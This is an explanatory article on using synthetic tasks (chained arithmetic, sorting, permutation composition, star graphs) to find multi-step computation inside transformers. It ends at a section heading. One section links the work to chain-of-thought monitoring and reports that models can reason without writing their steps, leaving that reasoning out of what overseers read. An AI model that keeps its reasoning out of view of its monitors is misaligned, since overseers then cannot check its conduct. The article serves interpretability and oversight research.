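# Using synthetic tasks to detect multi-step computation inside transformer models

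## What multi-step computation inside a transformer means

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Most of today's large language models are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. To find b when a=3+4 and b=a+5, a person works out that a is 7 and then adds 5. A transformer can reply "12" without writing out any intermediate steps. Multi-step computation inside a transformer means that, while producing a single symbol, one part of the network computes an intermediate result and a later part uses it. In this example, one part would compute the 7, and a later part would use the 7 to get 12.

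We cannot tell from the reply alone whether this happened. So researchers train small transformers on artificial problems whose intermediate values they know in advance, look for those values among the numbers inside the network, and alter them to see what changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs.

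### From a line of text to a prediction

A two-layer transformer might be given the input `a=3+4,b=a+5,b=?`. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the network handles. In a small arithmetic model, each letter, number and sign can be its own token, which makes fifteen here, and the model has to produce a sixteenth. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. Each of the fifteen positions then has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and the layers interact only by reading vectors from it and writing vectors to it.

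A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from some positions to others. Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small conventional network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Write $h_0$ for the starting vectors and $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez and colleagues give the computation as

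$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

For each position $t$, a head assigns a weight $A_{t,s}$ to every position $s$ that it may draw on. The weights are positive and add up to one, and they depend on how well a "query" vector computed at $t$ matches a "key" vector computed at $s$. The head then adds to the stream at $t$ the vector

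$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V\, h_s ,$$

where $h_s$ is the stream at position $s$ as the layer receives it, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. The condition $s \le t$ is causal masking: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

The two layers could divide up the sum as follows. In layer 1, a head at the first comma puts its weight on the 3 and the 4 and adds a blend of their vectors to the comma's stream. The MLP block turns that blend into a vector standing for 7. Because of causal masking, nothing after the comma can affect this vector, so it would be the same whatever question followed. In layer 2, a head at the question mark puts its weight on the comma and on the 5, and the MLP block turns the blend of 7 and 5 into a vector standing for 12. A last matrix converts the vector at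 the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and 12 scores highest. A forward pass is one such run, from the input to the prediction of one next token. Activations are the vectors the network computes along the way.

In a forward pass, the layers run in order, and each layer processes all fifteen positions at once. The head in layer 2 can use the 7 only because layer 1 has already finished. No head in layer 1 could have used it, because at that stage the stream holds only the starting vectors. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning without written steps in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning.

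Elhage and colleagues found two layers working in this way in small models that had attention heads and no MLP blocks. A one-layer model could do little more than predict the next token from the current token and a single earlier one. Some two-layer models developed induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. To make this possible, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it, and a head in the second layer uses those records to find the position just after the earlier A. Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

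### Steps in text and steps in one pass

A forward pass produces one token. The model then appends that token to its input and runs again, so a ten-token reply takes ten passes. A model that writes "a=7" before answering has the 7 in its input and only one addition left to do. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), written steps route the intermediate state through the output, whereas a direct answer has to compress it into the activations of a single pass. Pan and colleagues call reasoning with written steps explicit and reasoning without them implicit.

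The difference matters for safety because developers check AI systems partly by reading their chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this practice but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A model that can compute more without writing can leave more of its reasoning out of its text. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the same tests had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of this ability to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.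 It found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes add to the effect. To notice reasoning that a model doesn't write down, overseers will need a way to find it in the activations.

### Four ways to arrive at 12

An intermediate result is a value that a step-by-step solution needs and that appears in neither the input nor the required output. In the running example it is 7. Both exclusions have a practical purpose. For example, if the first equation were a=5+0, a researcher who found a 5 in the activations could not tell whether the network had computed it or copied it from the input. The intermediate result also depends on which solution the network uses. A network might add 4 and 5 first and then add 3, which would make its intermediate result 9, so a failed search for 7 would not prove that it took no steps.

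With that in hand, there are at least four things a network might be doing when it answers 12.

The network might recall the answer because it saw this problem followed by 12 in training and stored the pair. With numbers from 0 to 22 and only plus signs, there are 23³ = 12,167 problems of this form, few enough that a small network could plausibly store them all.

The model might use a shortcut, meaning a method that gives right answers on the training data without the intended steps but fails on other inputs. For example, it could ignore the letters and add the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. This gives 3+4+5=12, which is correct. If the second equation becomes b=5-a, the same rule still gives 12, but the correct answer is -2.

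Or the model might compute everything in parallel, without first finding that a is 7, by a method that gives the right answer on every input. A head at the question mark could put equal weight on the 3, the 4 and the 5. If the vectors for numbers encode their size along one direction, the MLP block receives the average, 4, and only has to turn it into 12. For b=5-a, the network would have to work out that the minus sign applies to both the 3 and the 4, and could then sum -3, -4 and 5 in one operation.

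Finally, it might take the steps: compute 7 in one layer and use it in a later one.

| Method | What the network computes | Answer for b=a+5 | Answer for b=5-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A stored answer | 12 | Right only if it stored this problem too |
| Shortcut | The numbers with the signs in front of them, summed at once | 12 | 12 (wrong) |
| Parallel | The numbers with their correct signs, summed at once | 12 | -2 |
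| Step by step | 7, then the answer from 7 and 5 | 12 | -2 |

Well-chosen inputs can reveal a shortcut, and problems absent from the training data can reveal recall. But the parallel and step-by-step methods give the same output for every input, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internals or finding a difference in what they need, such as the number of layers. A model can also use more than one of the four methods at once. Barez and colleagues warn that a computation researchers have located may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour.

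An experiment with chained sums shows that two networks of the same design can differ greatly inside even when they give the same answers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of one to five additions and subtractions, with the equations always in the order of calculation. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so totals wrapped round at 23 and every answer fit in one token. The network solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. They then trained the same kind of network on equations in shuffled order. It also scored 100% on two-step problems, but only 37% to 43% on five-step problems, depending on the order of the equations in the test.

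The errors were concentrated in problems where an equation subtracted a variable, as in b=5-a. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the network trained on shuffled data scored 92% when no equation did this, 20% when one did and 3% when four did. The accuracy of the network trained on ordered equations barely changed. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network trained on shuffled data had learned a shortcut, chaining the numbers together without computing the variables. This fits the results on long problems well but does not fully explain those on short ones, because about a quarter of the steps in their data subtract the variable and the network still solved the two-step problems. Testing the two networks only on two-step problems would have shown no difference between them.

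### Why the tasks are artificial

Researchers could study the same question with facts. To say in which country the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was born, a person thinks of Jane Austen and then of England, so "Jane Austen" is the intermediate result. But the novel's title often appears near the word "England" in pretraining text, and a model can answer from that association without identifying Austen. Pan and colleagues cite work in which removing such direct associations reduced performance on two-part questions by nearly a factor of three.

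Synthetic arithmetic avoids the problem if the network starts from random weights and trains only on the generated data. Researchers then know everything the network has seen and can choose test problems accordingly. Lin and colleagues generated 25,000 problem templates for each length from two to five steps, and named the variables with random letters so that alphabetical order would not reveal the order of calculation. They also removed any test problem whose first two or more steps appeared in a training problem. If the training data contained `f=1+2,s=3-f`, the test could not contain `a=1+2,b=3-a,c=b+5`, because a network that had memorized the value of b would have only one addition left to do.

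A generator also supplies as much data as needed, labeled with the correct value of every intermediate result. Generators for other tasks, such as picking the k-th smallest number from a list, do the same. Perhaps more usefully, a generator can produce matched pairs of problems, which give cleaner comparisons than ordinary text usually does. For example, replacing 3+4 with 2+5 changes both numbers but leaves a at 7, while replacing it with 3+6 changes only one number but raises a to 9.

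Two techniques rely on these known values. Probing trains a small classifier to read a chosen quantity, here the value of a, from the network's activations. A good score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it. A probe can therefore find information that no later layer uses. Activation patching tests directly whether the network uses what an activation contains, by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input and measuring how the output changes. If replacing the vector at the first comma with the one from the run with 3+6 changes the answer from 12 to 14, the answer depends on something in that vector.

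## How many steps sorting and selection need

To find the third-smallest number in the list 7, 2, 9, 4, a person might pick out the three smallest numbers (2, 4 and 7) and then take the largest. This method (method A) has two steps, and the second can't start until the first has finished. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) assumed these two steps in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, their study of how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, solved problems of this kind.

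A transformer can find the answer with only one attention head and one MLP block, without picking out the three smallest numbers. So before looking for steps inside a network, a researcher should work out the task's minimum serial depth, which is the number of operations that must run in sequence.

### A one-layer method for the k-th smallest number

Method B counts instead of selecting. For each possible number v, it counts how many numbers in the list are at most v:

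| v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed numbers that are at most v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The count first reaches 3 at v=7, so 7 is the third-smallest number.

A transformer can do all of this counting at once. Suppose that the possible numbers run from 1 to $N$, that every list has $m$ distinct numbers, and that $k$ never changes. Let each number $v$ have its own direction in the residual stream, a vector $e_v$ of length one at right angles to all the others. A head at the last position puts equal weight on the listed numbers $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and adds their average to the stream:

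$$\frac{1}{m}\left(e_{x_1} + e_{x_2} + \dots + e_{x_m}\right).$$

The component of this average along $e_v$, written $h_v$, is $1/m$ if $v$ is in the list and 0 if it isn't. In the example, $h_2$, $h_4$, $h_7$ and $h_9$ are 1/4 and the rest are 0. The average loses the order of the list, but the answer doesn't depend on the order.

The MLP block then turns this record into an answer. In its simplest form, an MLP block computes weighted sums of its inputs, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and combines what is left in further weighted sums. The count for $v$ is itself a weighted sum, $c_v = m(h_1 + \dots + h_v)$, so two hidden units can test whether it has reached $k$:

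$$s_v = \mathrm{ReLU}(c_v - k + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c_v - k).$$

Because $c_v$ is a whole number, $s_v$ is 1 if $c_v \ge k$ and 0 otherwise. With $k=3$, $s_v$ is $0-0=0$ at $v=6$, $1-0=1$ at $v=7$ and $2-1=1$ at $v=9$. Finally, the block adds $s_v - s_{v-1}$ to the logit for $v$, with $s_0 = 0$. This difference is 1 at the number where the count first reaches $k$ and 0 everywhere else, so the network outputs 7.

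The derivation depends on the list length, the range of numbers and whether numbers can repeat. The factor $m$ is part of the MLP's weights, so on a list twice as long the counts would be half their correct size. The MLP also needs $2N$ hidden units, which is practical for numbers up to 50 but impractical for numbers up to a billion. If lists could repeat numbers, the head would record how often each one occurs. The same MLP would then give the right answer if repeats count separately, which makes 2 the second-smallest number in 2, 2, 4, but the wrong answer if they count once.

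This shows that weights for method B exist, but not that training would find them. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found something like part of method B in one-layer networks trained to report how often each symbol occurs in a sequence of 10 symbols from an alphabet of 32. In one version, the attention weights were the same for every input, so attention could only blend the symbols and the MLP had to do the counting. One such network, with 64 directions and 64 hidden units, reached 100% accuracy. Its learned attention weights were fairly even, at about 0.16 for a position's own symbol and 0.09 for each of the others.

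The counting method that Behrens and colleagues derived for such networks uses at least one direction and one hidden unit per symbol. Some trained networks worked with fewer directions, because a count only has to be closer to the right whole number than to the next one. But none of them had to add counts across different symbols, which method B does.

### Sorting one number per forward pass

The work in a single forward pass also depends on what the network has to write. Suppose the input is `7 2 9 4 SEP`, where SEP marks the end of the list, and the network has to write the whole list in ascending order, one number per pass. Once it has written 2 and 4, those numbers are in its input, so to write the third-smallest number, 7, it only has to find the smallest listed number larger than 4.

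A one-layer transformer with no MLP block can sort lists of 10 different numbers between 0 and 50. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied such a network in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. It had two attention heads and a 96-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on 150,000 lists. The design comes from *Mech Interp Challenge: October* (2023), a puzzle that Callum McDougall set for interpretability researchers.

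To see what each head does, Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied its weight matrices together to get two tables, each with a row and a column for every token:

$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U.$$

Here $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, and the other matrices belong to the attention head. The QK circuit, $W_{QK}$, gives the attention score between each current token and each token it might attend to. The OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token.

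In the trained network, QK scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one and fall off for numbers further up. If the list contains 2, 4, 7 and 9 and the current token is 4, most of the attention goes to 7, and little goes to 2 and 4 because they aren't larger than 4. The OV circuit copies the attended number because the values on its diagonal are high, so attending to 7 raises the logit for 7. The network sorts with 100% accuracy and needs no intermediate result.

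### How two heads share one step

One attention head is enough for this method. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a network with two, the heads divided the computation in one of three main ways, depending on the training lists.

With lists drawn uniformly at random, the two heads split the number range into blocks. Early in training they copied overlapping sets of numbers, but later each copied only the numbers in its own blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals think this helps because QK scores can fall off more steeply over a smaller block, which separates neighbouring numbers better. If the current number is 10 and the candidates are 12 and 15, the difference between their scores is three times the slope. Across many datasets, the slope multiplied by the average gap between neighbours in the sorted lists stayed roughly constant, as this explanation predicts. They did not test the explanation by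 changing the slopes directly.

The split made the network's predictions worse in rare cases. When the next number lay far above the current one, in another block, the average loss (prediction error) was between 0.30 and 0.62, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 in the common cases.

On lists with smaller and less varied gaps, one head copied every number. The other attended to similar numbers, but the diagonal of its OV circuit was negative, so it lowered their logits. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy suppression, after a similar mechanism in GPT-2. When they replaced the suppressing head's output with its average over the dataset, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly. They conclude that the head makes the network a little more confident in its answers.

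The two heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. They therefore don't form two steps in which one head proposes an answer and the other corrects it.

In the third arrangement, one head did the sorting and the other was almost switched off. To find out what decides between the three, Urdshals and Urdshals varied the spread of the gaps while keeping the average gap close to 5:

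| Variance of the gaps | What the two heads did |
|---|---|
| 4.9 to 6.8 | One head sorted alone |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copied, the other suppressed |
| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads split the number range |

The average gap and the variance don't by themselves determine which mechanism a model learns. Lists of 10 numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 led to copy suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with the same average gap and a variance of 2.3 led to one head sorting alone.

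### Counting ranks

Another way to sort is to work out each number's final position. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, wrote a program for this in RASP, a language they designed so that each operation matches something a transformer can do. Its "select" operation marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Together they act as an attention head. Other operations act on each position separately, as an MLP block does.

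For each number, the sorting program counts how many numbers in the list are smaller. For 7, 2, 9, 4 the counts are 2, 0, 3, 1. The program then moves each number to the position that matches its count, counting positions from 0, which produces 2, 4, 7, 9. The same counts solve the selection problem, because the third-smallest number is the one with exactly two numbers below it. The counts are intermediate results, and the program needs two attention layers, one to compute them and one to use them.

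The program also needs every position to have access to the whole list. Weiss and colleagues worked with transformers that allow this, but with causal masking the counts become 0, 0, 2, 1. The 7 comes first, so there is nothing before it to count, and the count for the 9 misses the 4. A causal network has to make these comparisons at positions after the list, as Method B and the list-sorting transformer do.

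In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues adapted RASP to causal masking and to writing one token at a time. Their version can take the minimum over the marked positions as well as the average. This lets a one-line program sort by marking the numbers larger than the current one and taking their minimum as the next number. They describe repeated passes as an outer loop around the network.

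The order of the output can matter just as much. In 381+619=1000, the first digit of the answer depends on carries from every column. If the network writes the units first, each digit depends only on its own column and a carry, which the network can recover from the previous column. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on both formats, with each digit's place labelled, and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most networks that wrote the units first solved these sums after training on lengths above 40. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order failed until the training data contained more long carries.

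Research on internal steps should therefore use tasks that require a single output token, so that the network has no earlier output to use. Even then, one layer may be enough to solve the task, as in method B.

### Checking with shallower networks

A RASP program shows that a transformer could solve a task in a certain way, but a trained transformer may solve it differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small trained transformers into a RASP-like language and removes the parts that barely affect the output. This often produced short, readable programs for networks that could handle inputs longer than those in their training data, but it did not succeed on networks that couldn't.

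A simpler check is to train a network with fewer layers than the program uses. Weiss and colleagues did this for several tasks, including sorting lists of up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100. Their networks produced the whole output at once instead of one token per pass. In the table, "double histogram" means reporting, for each symbol, how many different symbols occur as often as it does.

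| Task | Two layers | One layer | One layer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Reverse | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Double histogram | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |

Removing a layer ruined performance on reversing but barely affected sorting. The one-layer sorting networks spread their attention fairly evenly, and Weiss and colleagues think they used a bucket sort, which tallies how often each symbol occurs and then uses the tallies to work out which symbol belongs at each position. This is close to method B and also relies on a limited alphabet, whereas the rank-counting program works for an alphabet of any size. Training can also produce rank counting. When Weiss and colleagues rewarded a network for matching the program's attention patterns, it developed similar ones and sorted with 99.0% accuracy.

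The table includes the last column because removing a layer also removes attention heads. On the double histogram, a one-layer network with twice the heads and twice the embedding size recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the missing layer accounts for only part of the drop.

If a shallow network learns the task, the task doesn't need the extra layers. Failure is weaker evidence, because a shallow solution may exist that training didn't find. For instance, Behrens and colleagues hand-built a counting network with only four directions in its residual stream, but their training runs never produced a solution that small. Researchers should therefore look for the shallowest known solution on paper before they start training, or pick a task with a proven depth requirement.

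Even when one layer is enough for a task, a two-layer network may learn to depend on both. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, which one layer can do. They started 100 networks from different random weights, drawn at the same scale in both layers. Removing the second attention layer reduced accuracy to about zero in 26 of them and made no difference in the rest. Every network depended on the second layer when that layer's starting weights were slightly larger, and none did when the first layer's were slightly larger.

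All the networks sorted 16-number lists almost perfectly, but those that used only the first attention layer failed on sets of consecutive numbers, such as 20 to 35 in shuffled order. Small gaps between numbers are rare in short lists but become common as lists get longer, so these networks also failed on longer lists. Networks that used both layers still worked. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one attention layer did better on longer lists. Success on longer inputs therefore does not by itself show that a network takes more steps.

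The networks that used both layers seemed to pass an intermediate result between them, though not one a person would write down. At typical gaps, the first layer appeared to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searched between the current number and that limit. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer's attention usually moved higher too, up to a point. A researcher who searched these networks only for ranks would probably miss this intermediate result.

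## Choosing a task whose steps must be done in order

A network can sort numbers in one layer because it can compare them all at once. To study multi-step computation, a researcher needs a task in which each operation depends on the result of another, with too many operations for the network to merge into one.

Suppose the task is to follow a chain of links, and each layer can follow only one link. A chain of five links then requires five layers, because each layer needs the result of the previous one. A four-layer network fails no matter how wide it is. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers.

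### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output one bit. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here, and in both the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. A gate can read any number of inputs, and it can take a majority vote as well as compute AND, OR and NOT. Majority votes let a circuit count in a few levels, so sorting and multiplication are in TC0.
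- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. Each gate is an AND, OR or NOT and reads at most two inputs.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Computer scientists generally believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0. Their proof assumes the network's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to count positions.

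### Three objects and five objects

Permutation composition separates the two classes, if they differ. The input is a series of rearrangements of a row of objects, and the answer is the final order. Each rearrangement acts on the row left by the previous ones, so the task looks sequential. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses this task as a model of state tracking in general.

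Two moves are enough to build every rearrangement of three objects. R moves the last object to the front, and S reverses the row. Starting from ABC, the moves R, S, R, R, S produce CAB, BAC, CBA, ACB and BCA in turn.

A network can get to BCA without working out the rows in between. Reversing the row and then shifting right has the same effect as shifting left and then reversing. So each R counts as +1 if an even number of reversals came before it, and as −1 otherwise. If $r_i$ is 1 when move $i$ is a shift and 0 when it is a reversal, and $f_i$ is the number of reversals before move $i$, then

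$$\text{net shift} = \sum_i r_i\,(-1)^{f_i} \bmod 3.$$

In the example, the two reversals cancel. The first R counts as +1 and the other two as −1 each, so the net shift is one place to the left, which turns ABC into BCA. For any number of moves, the method takes two rounds of counting, one for the reversals and one for the signed shifts, so the task is in TC0.

Nobody knows a method like this for five objects. A network can count swaps to compute whether the overall rearrangement is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possibilities. But the 60 even rearrangements, which form the group A5, don't break down further into parts whose order doesn't matter.

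David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete, meaning that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as one of this kind. A circuit can compose a sequence of permutations in logarithmic depth by combining neighbouring ones in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, so eight permutations take three rounds. If a TC0 circuit, which has fixed depth, could do this for sequences of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

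So the claim that five objects need more depth as the sequence grows depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. Li and colleagues state the claim as a fact. Even the assumption implies only that the depth must grow, not that it must grow as fast as the logarithm of the sequence length. AI systems have recently settled many open problems in complexity theory, but the question of whether TC0 and NC1 differ is not among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of work by an internal OpenAI model.

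No assumption is needed to show that a weaker kind of network, one that stores every number with the same few bits however long the input is, can't reliably count. On long strings of random bits, such a network can do barely better than chance at telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

### Taking away the chain of thought

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use these classes to work out what a transformer can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given depth $d$ and size $n^s$ can reach on inputs $x$ of length $n$ with correct answers $y(x)$:

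$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \max_C \Pr_x\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,].$$

The main theorem concerns a model that writes a chain of thought, which is then replaced by text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler. The replacement discards the work of all the passes that wrote the chain, so the answer comes from a fixed number of passes, which amount to a circuit of fixed depth. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling for such circuits, however it was trained.

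A second theorem limits how closely a fixed-depth circuit can imitate the model's chains. Let $\eta$ measure the difference between the circuit's distribution of chains and the model's, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they have no chain in common. The model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most $\eta$. On a task with a ceiling near zero, an accurate model must therefore write chains that such a circuit almost never produces. He et al. also show that a fixed-depth circuit can read the answer from the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model answers in one pass.

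To test the theory, He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine 8 to 128 elements. One set of networks learned to write the running result after each element. On A5, these networks scored 100% at every length, but between 1.5% and 1.9% (chance is 1.7%) when the researchers replaced the running results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template.

Another set had to answer in a single pass. With four layers and 128 elements, they did as follows:

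| Task | Chance | Ceiling for long inputs | Accuracy in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1 |
| Even rearrangements of four objects, plus a count modulo 5 | 1/60 | 1 | About 1/4 |
| All rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60, if TC0 and NC1 differ | About 1/60 |
| Even rearrangements of five objects (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60, if TC0 and NC1 differ | About 1/60 |

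On the four-object task, the networks used counting to narrow the answer to four possibilities and guessed among them. A fixed-depth solution exists, but the networks didn't learn it during training.

More layers let the networks track longer sequences. On A5, two layers gave the right running result for about 8 elements, four layers for about 30 and eight layers for about 110. The theory doesn't predict these numbers, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit can store every answer. Two layers handled about 8 elements, so a researcher can't equate one layer with one step.

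The single-pass networks had the advantage of being trained with the correct running result as a target at every position. When He and colleagues used only the final answer as the target, the networks stayed at chance on every group task, including adding eight numbers modulo 60, which the same kind of network had learned to do in one pass with the extra targets. Failure can therefore come from a weak training signal as well as from too few layers.

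Networks that learned to write only every second running result, or fewer, also stayed at chance, probably again because the signal was weak. When they wrote every second result, each step needed only two new elements, far fewer than the 30 or so that four layers could track. He and colleagues present this result as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain half as long also grows with the input.

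Larger models relied on their chains of thought even where the theory doesn't require it. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 62% of four-element A5 problems and 60% of the modulo-60 problems when it could reason in writing, but about 1% of each when filler replaced its reasoning. He et al. had expected almost no drop on the modulo-60 problems. Such a drop shows that a model depended on its chain of thought, but it doesn't show that the task required one.

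### Six families of task

In the table, every number, node name and rearrangement is a single token. Each rearrangement is a code that gives the new positions of five objects, so 21345 swaps the first two.

| Task | Example and answer | Intermediate results | Where the information is | Easiest shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained modular arithmetic | `a=3+4,b=a+5,c=b-2,c=?` Answer: 10 | a=7, b=12 | Equations in the prompt, arithmetic in the weights | Add the numbers with the signs in front of them |
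| Path finding in a tree | `2>5 4>9 7>2 9>1 4>7 9>3`, root 4, goal 5, first step? Answer: 7 | 2 is the parent of 5 | Prompt | Rule out children of the root that have no children |
| Star graph | `1-7 5-2 9-1 2-8 5-9 8-4`, start 5, target 7, first step? Answer: 9 | 1 is next to 7 | Prompt | Pick the longest branch, if lengths differ |
| Permutation composition | `21345 13245 12354` Answer: 31254 | 31245 after two moves | Moves in the prompt, rules for combining them in the weights | Count swaps to rule out half the answers, then guess |
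| Bracket matching | `(()))(` balanced? Answer: no | Nesting depths 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0 | Prompt | Check that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones |
| Chain of facts | Who employs Ada's mother? Answer: Acme | Ruth, Ada's mother | Weights | Link Ada directly with Acme |

Bracket matching and chained arithmetic don't need a network whose depth grows with the length of the input. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a network can compute every nesting depth at once, then check that none is negative and the last is zero. The method for three objects also works for chained sums. An equation such as `b=5-a` reverses the sign of everything before it, just as S reverses the direction of a shift. If the equations are in order, a network can count these reversals, give each number its correct sign and add them all together.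 High accuracy on long chains of sums therefore doesn't prove that a network works step by step.

Composing permutations of five objects has the strongest theoretical argument for requiring network depth, but the intermediate results depend on how the network computes the answer. Suppose the first two moves turn 12345 into 31245. A network that combines moves in pairs may start with the second and third moves and never compute 31245.

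Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so tracing a path back from the goal never involves a choice, whereas going forward from the root does. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier experiment in which a trained network traced the path backwards internally before writing it forwards.

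The nodes in graph tasks don't quite fit the definition of an intermediate result, because the prompt already names them all. But it doesn't state how each node relates to the goal. Finding "2" in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network computed an intermediate result. The evidence is stronger if "2" appears where the network must use the parent of the goal.

Chains of facts add a problem because the network has to retrieve a name, such as Ruth, before it can look up her employer, so the second fact has to be available in a later layer than the first. Researchers also can't change a stored fact by editing the prompt, which makes it harder to build matched pairs of problems.

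### A star graph worked by hand

A star graph has several branches that meet only at a central node. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, give a model the edges in random order, the central node and the end of one branch, and ask which neighbour of the centre leads there. Here is a graph with three branches of three edges each, with 5 at the centre and 7 as the target:

`8-4 5-9 3-6 1-7 5-2 6-0 9-1 2-8 5-3`

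The candidates are 9, 2 and 3. The target appears only in `1-7`, so the next node is 1. The other edge with a 1 is `9-1`, which leads to 9, and `5-9` connects 9 to the centre, so the answer is 9. You can't find the answer by looking only at the candidates, since each appears twice, once with 5 and once with a node further out.

Now cut the two wrong branches down to one edge:

`5-9 1-7 5-2 9-1 5-3`

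If the wrong branches have only one edge, 9 still appears twice, but 2 and 3 appear only once. A network can then ignore the target and pick the neighbour of 5 that appears twice. If the wrong branches have two edges, all three candidates appear twice, but the paths through 2 and 3 end one edge later, while the path through 9 continues. A network that has learned that targets are always three edges away can find the right branch by looking only two edges out.

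Branches also need at least three edges. With only two, the answer is right next to the target, and Xu and colleagues exclude such graphs because an induction head could solve them.

They count one step per edge, so a branch of $m$ edges takes $m$ steps. Fewer steps can be enough, because if every node looks up its neighbour's neighbour at the same time, and this is repeated, the distance covered doubles each round. Still, branch length mattered far more than graph size in their tests. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of five edges (51 nodes) but not graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes).

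### Rules for building the data

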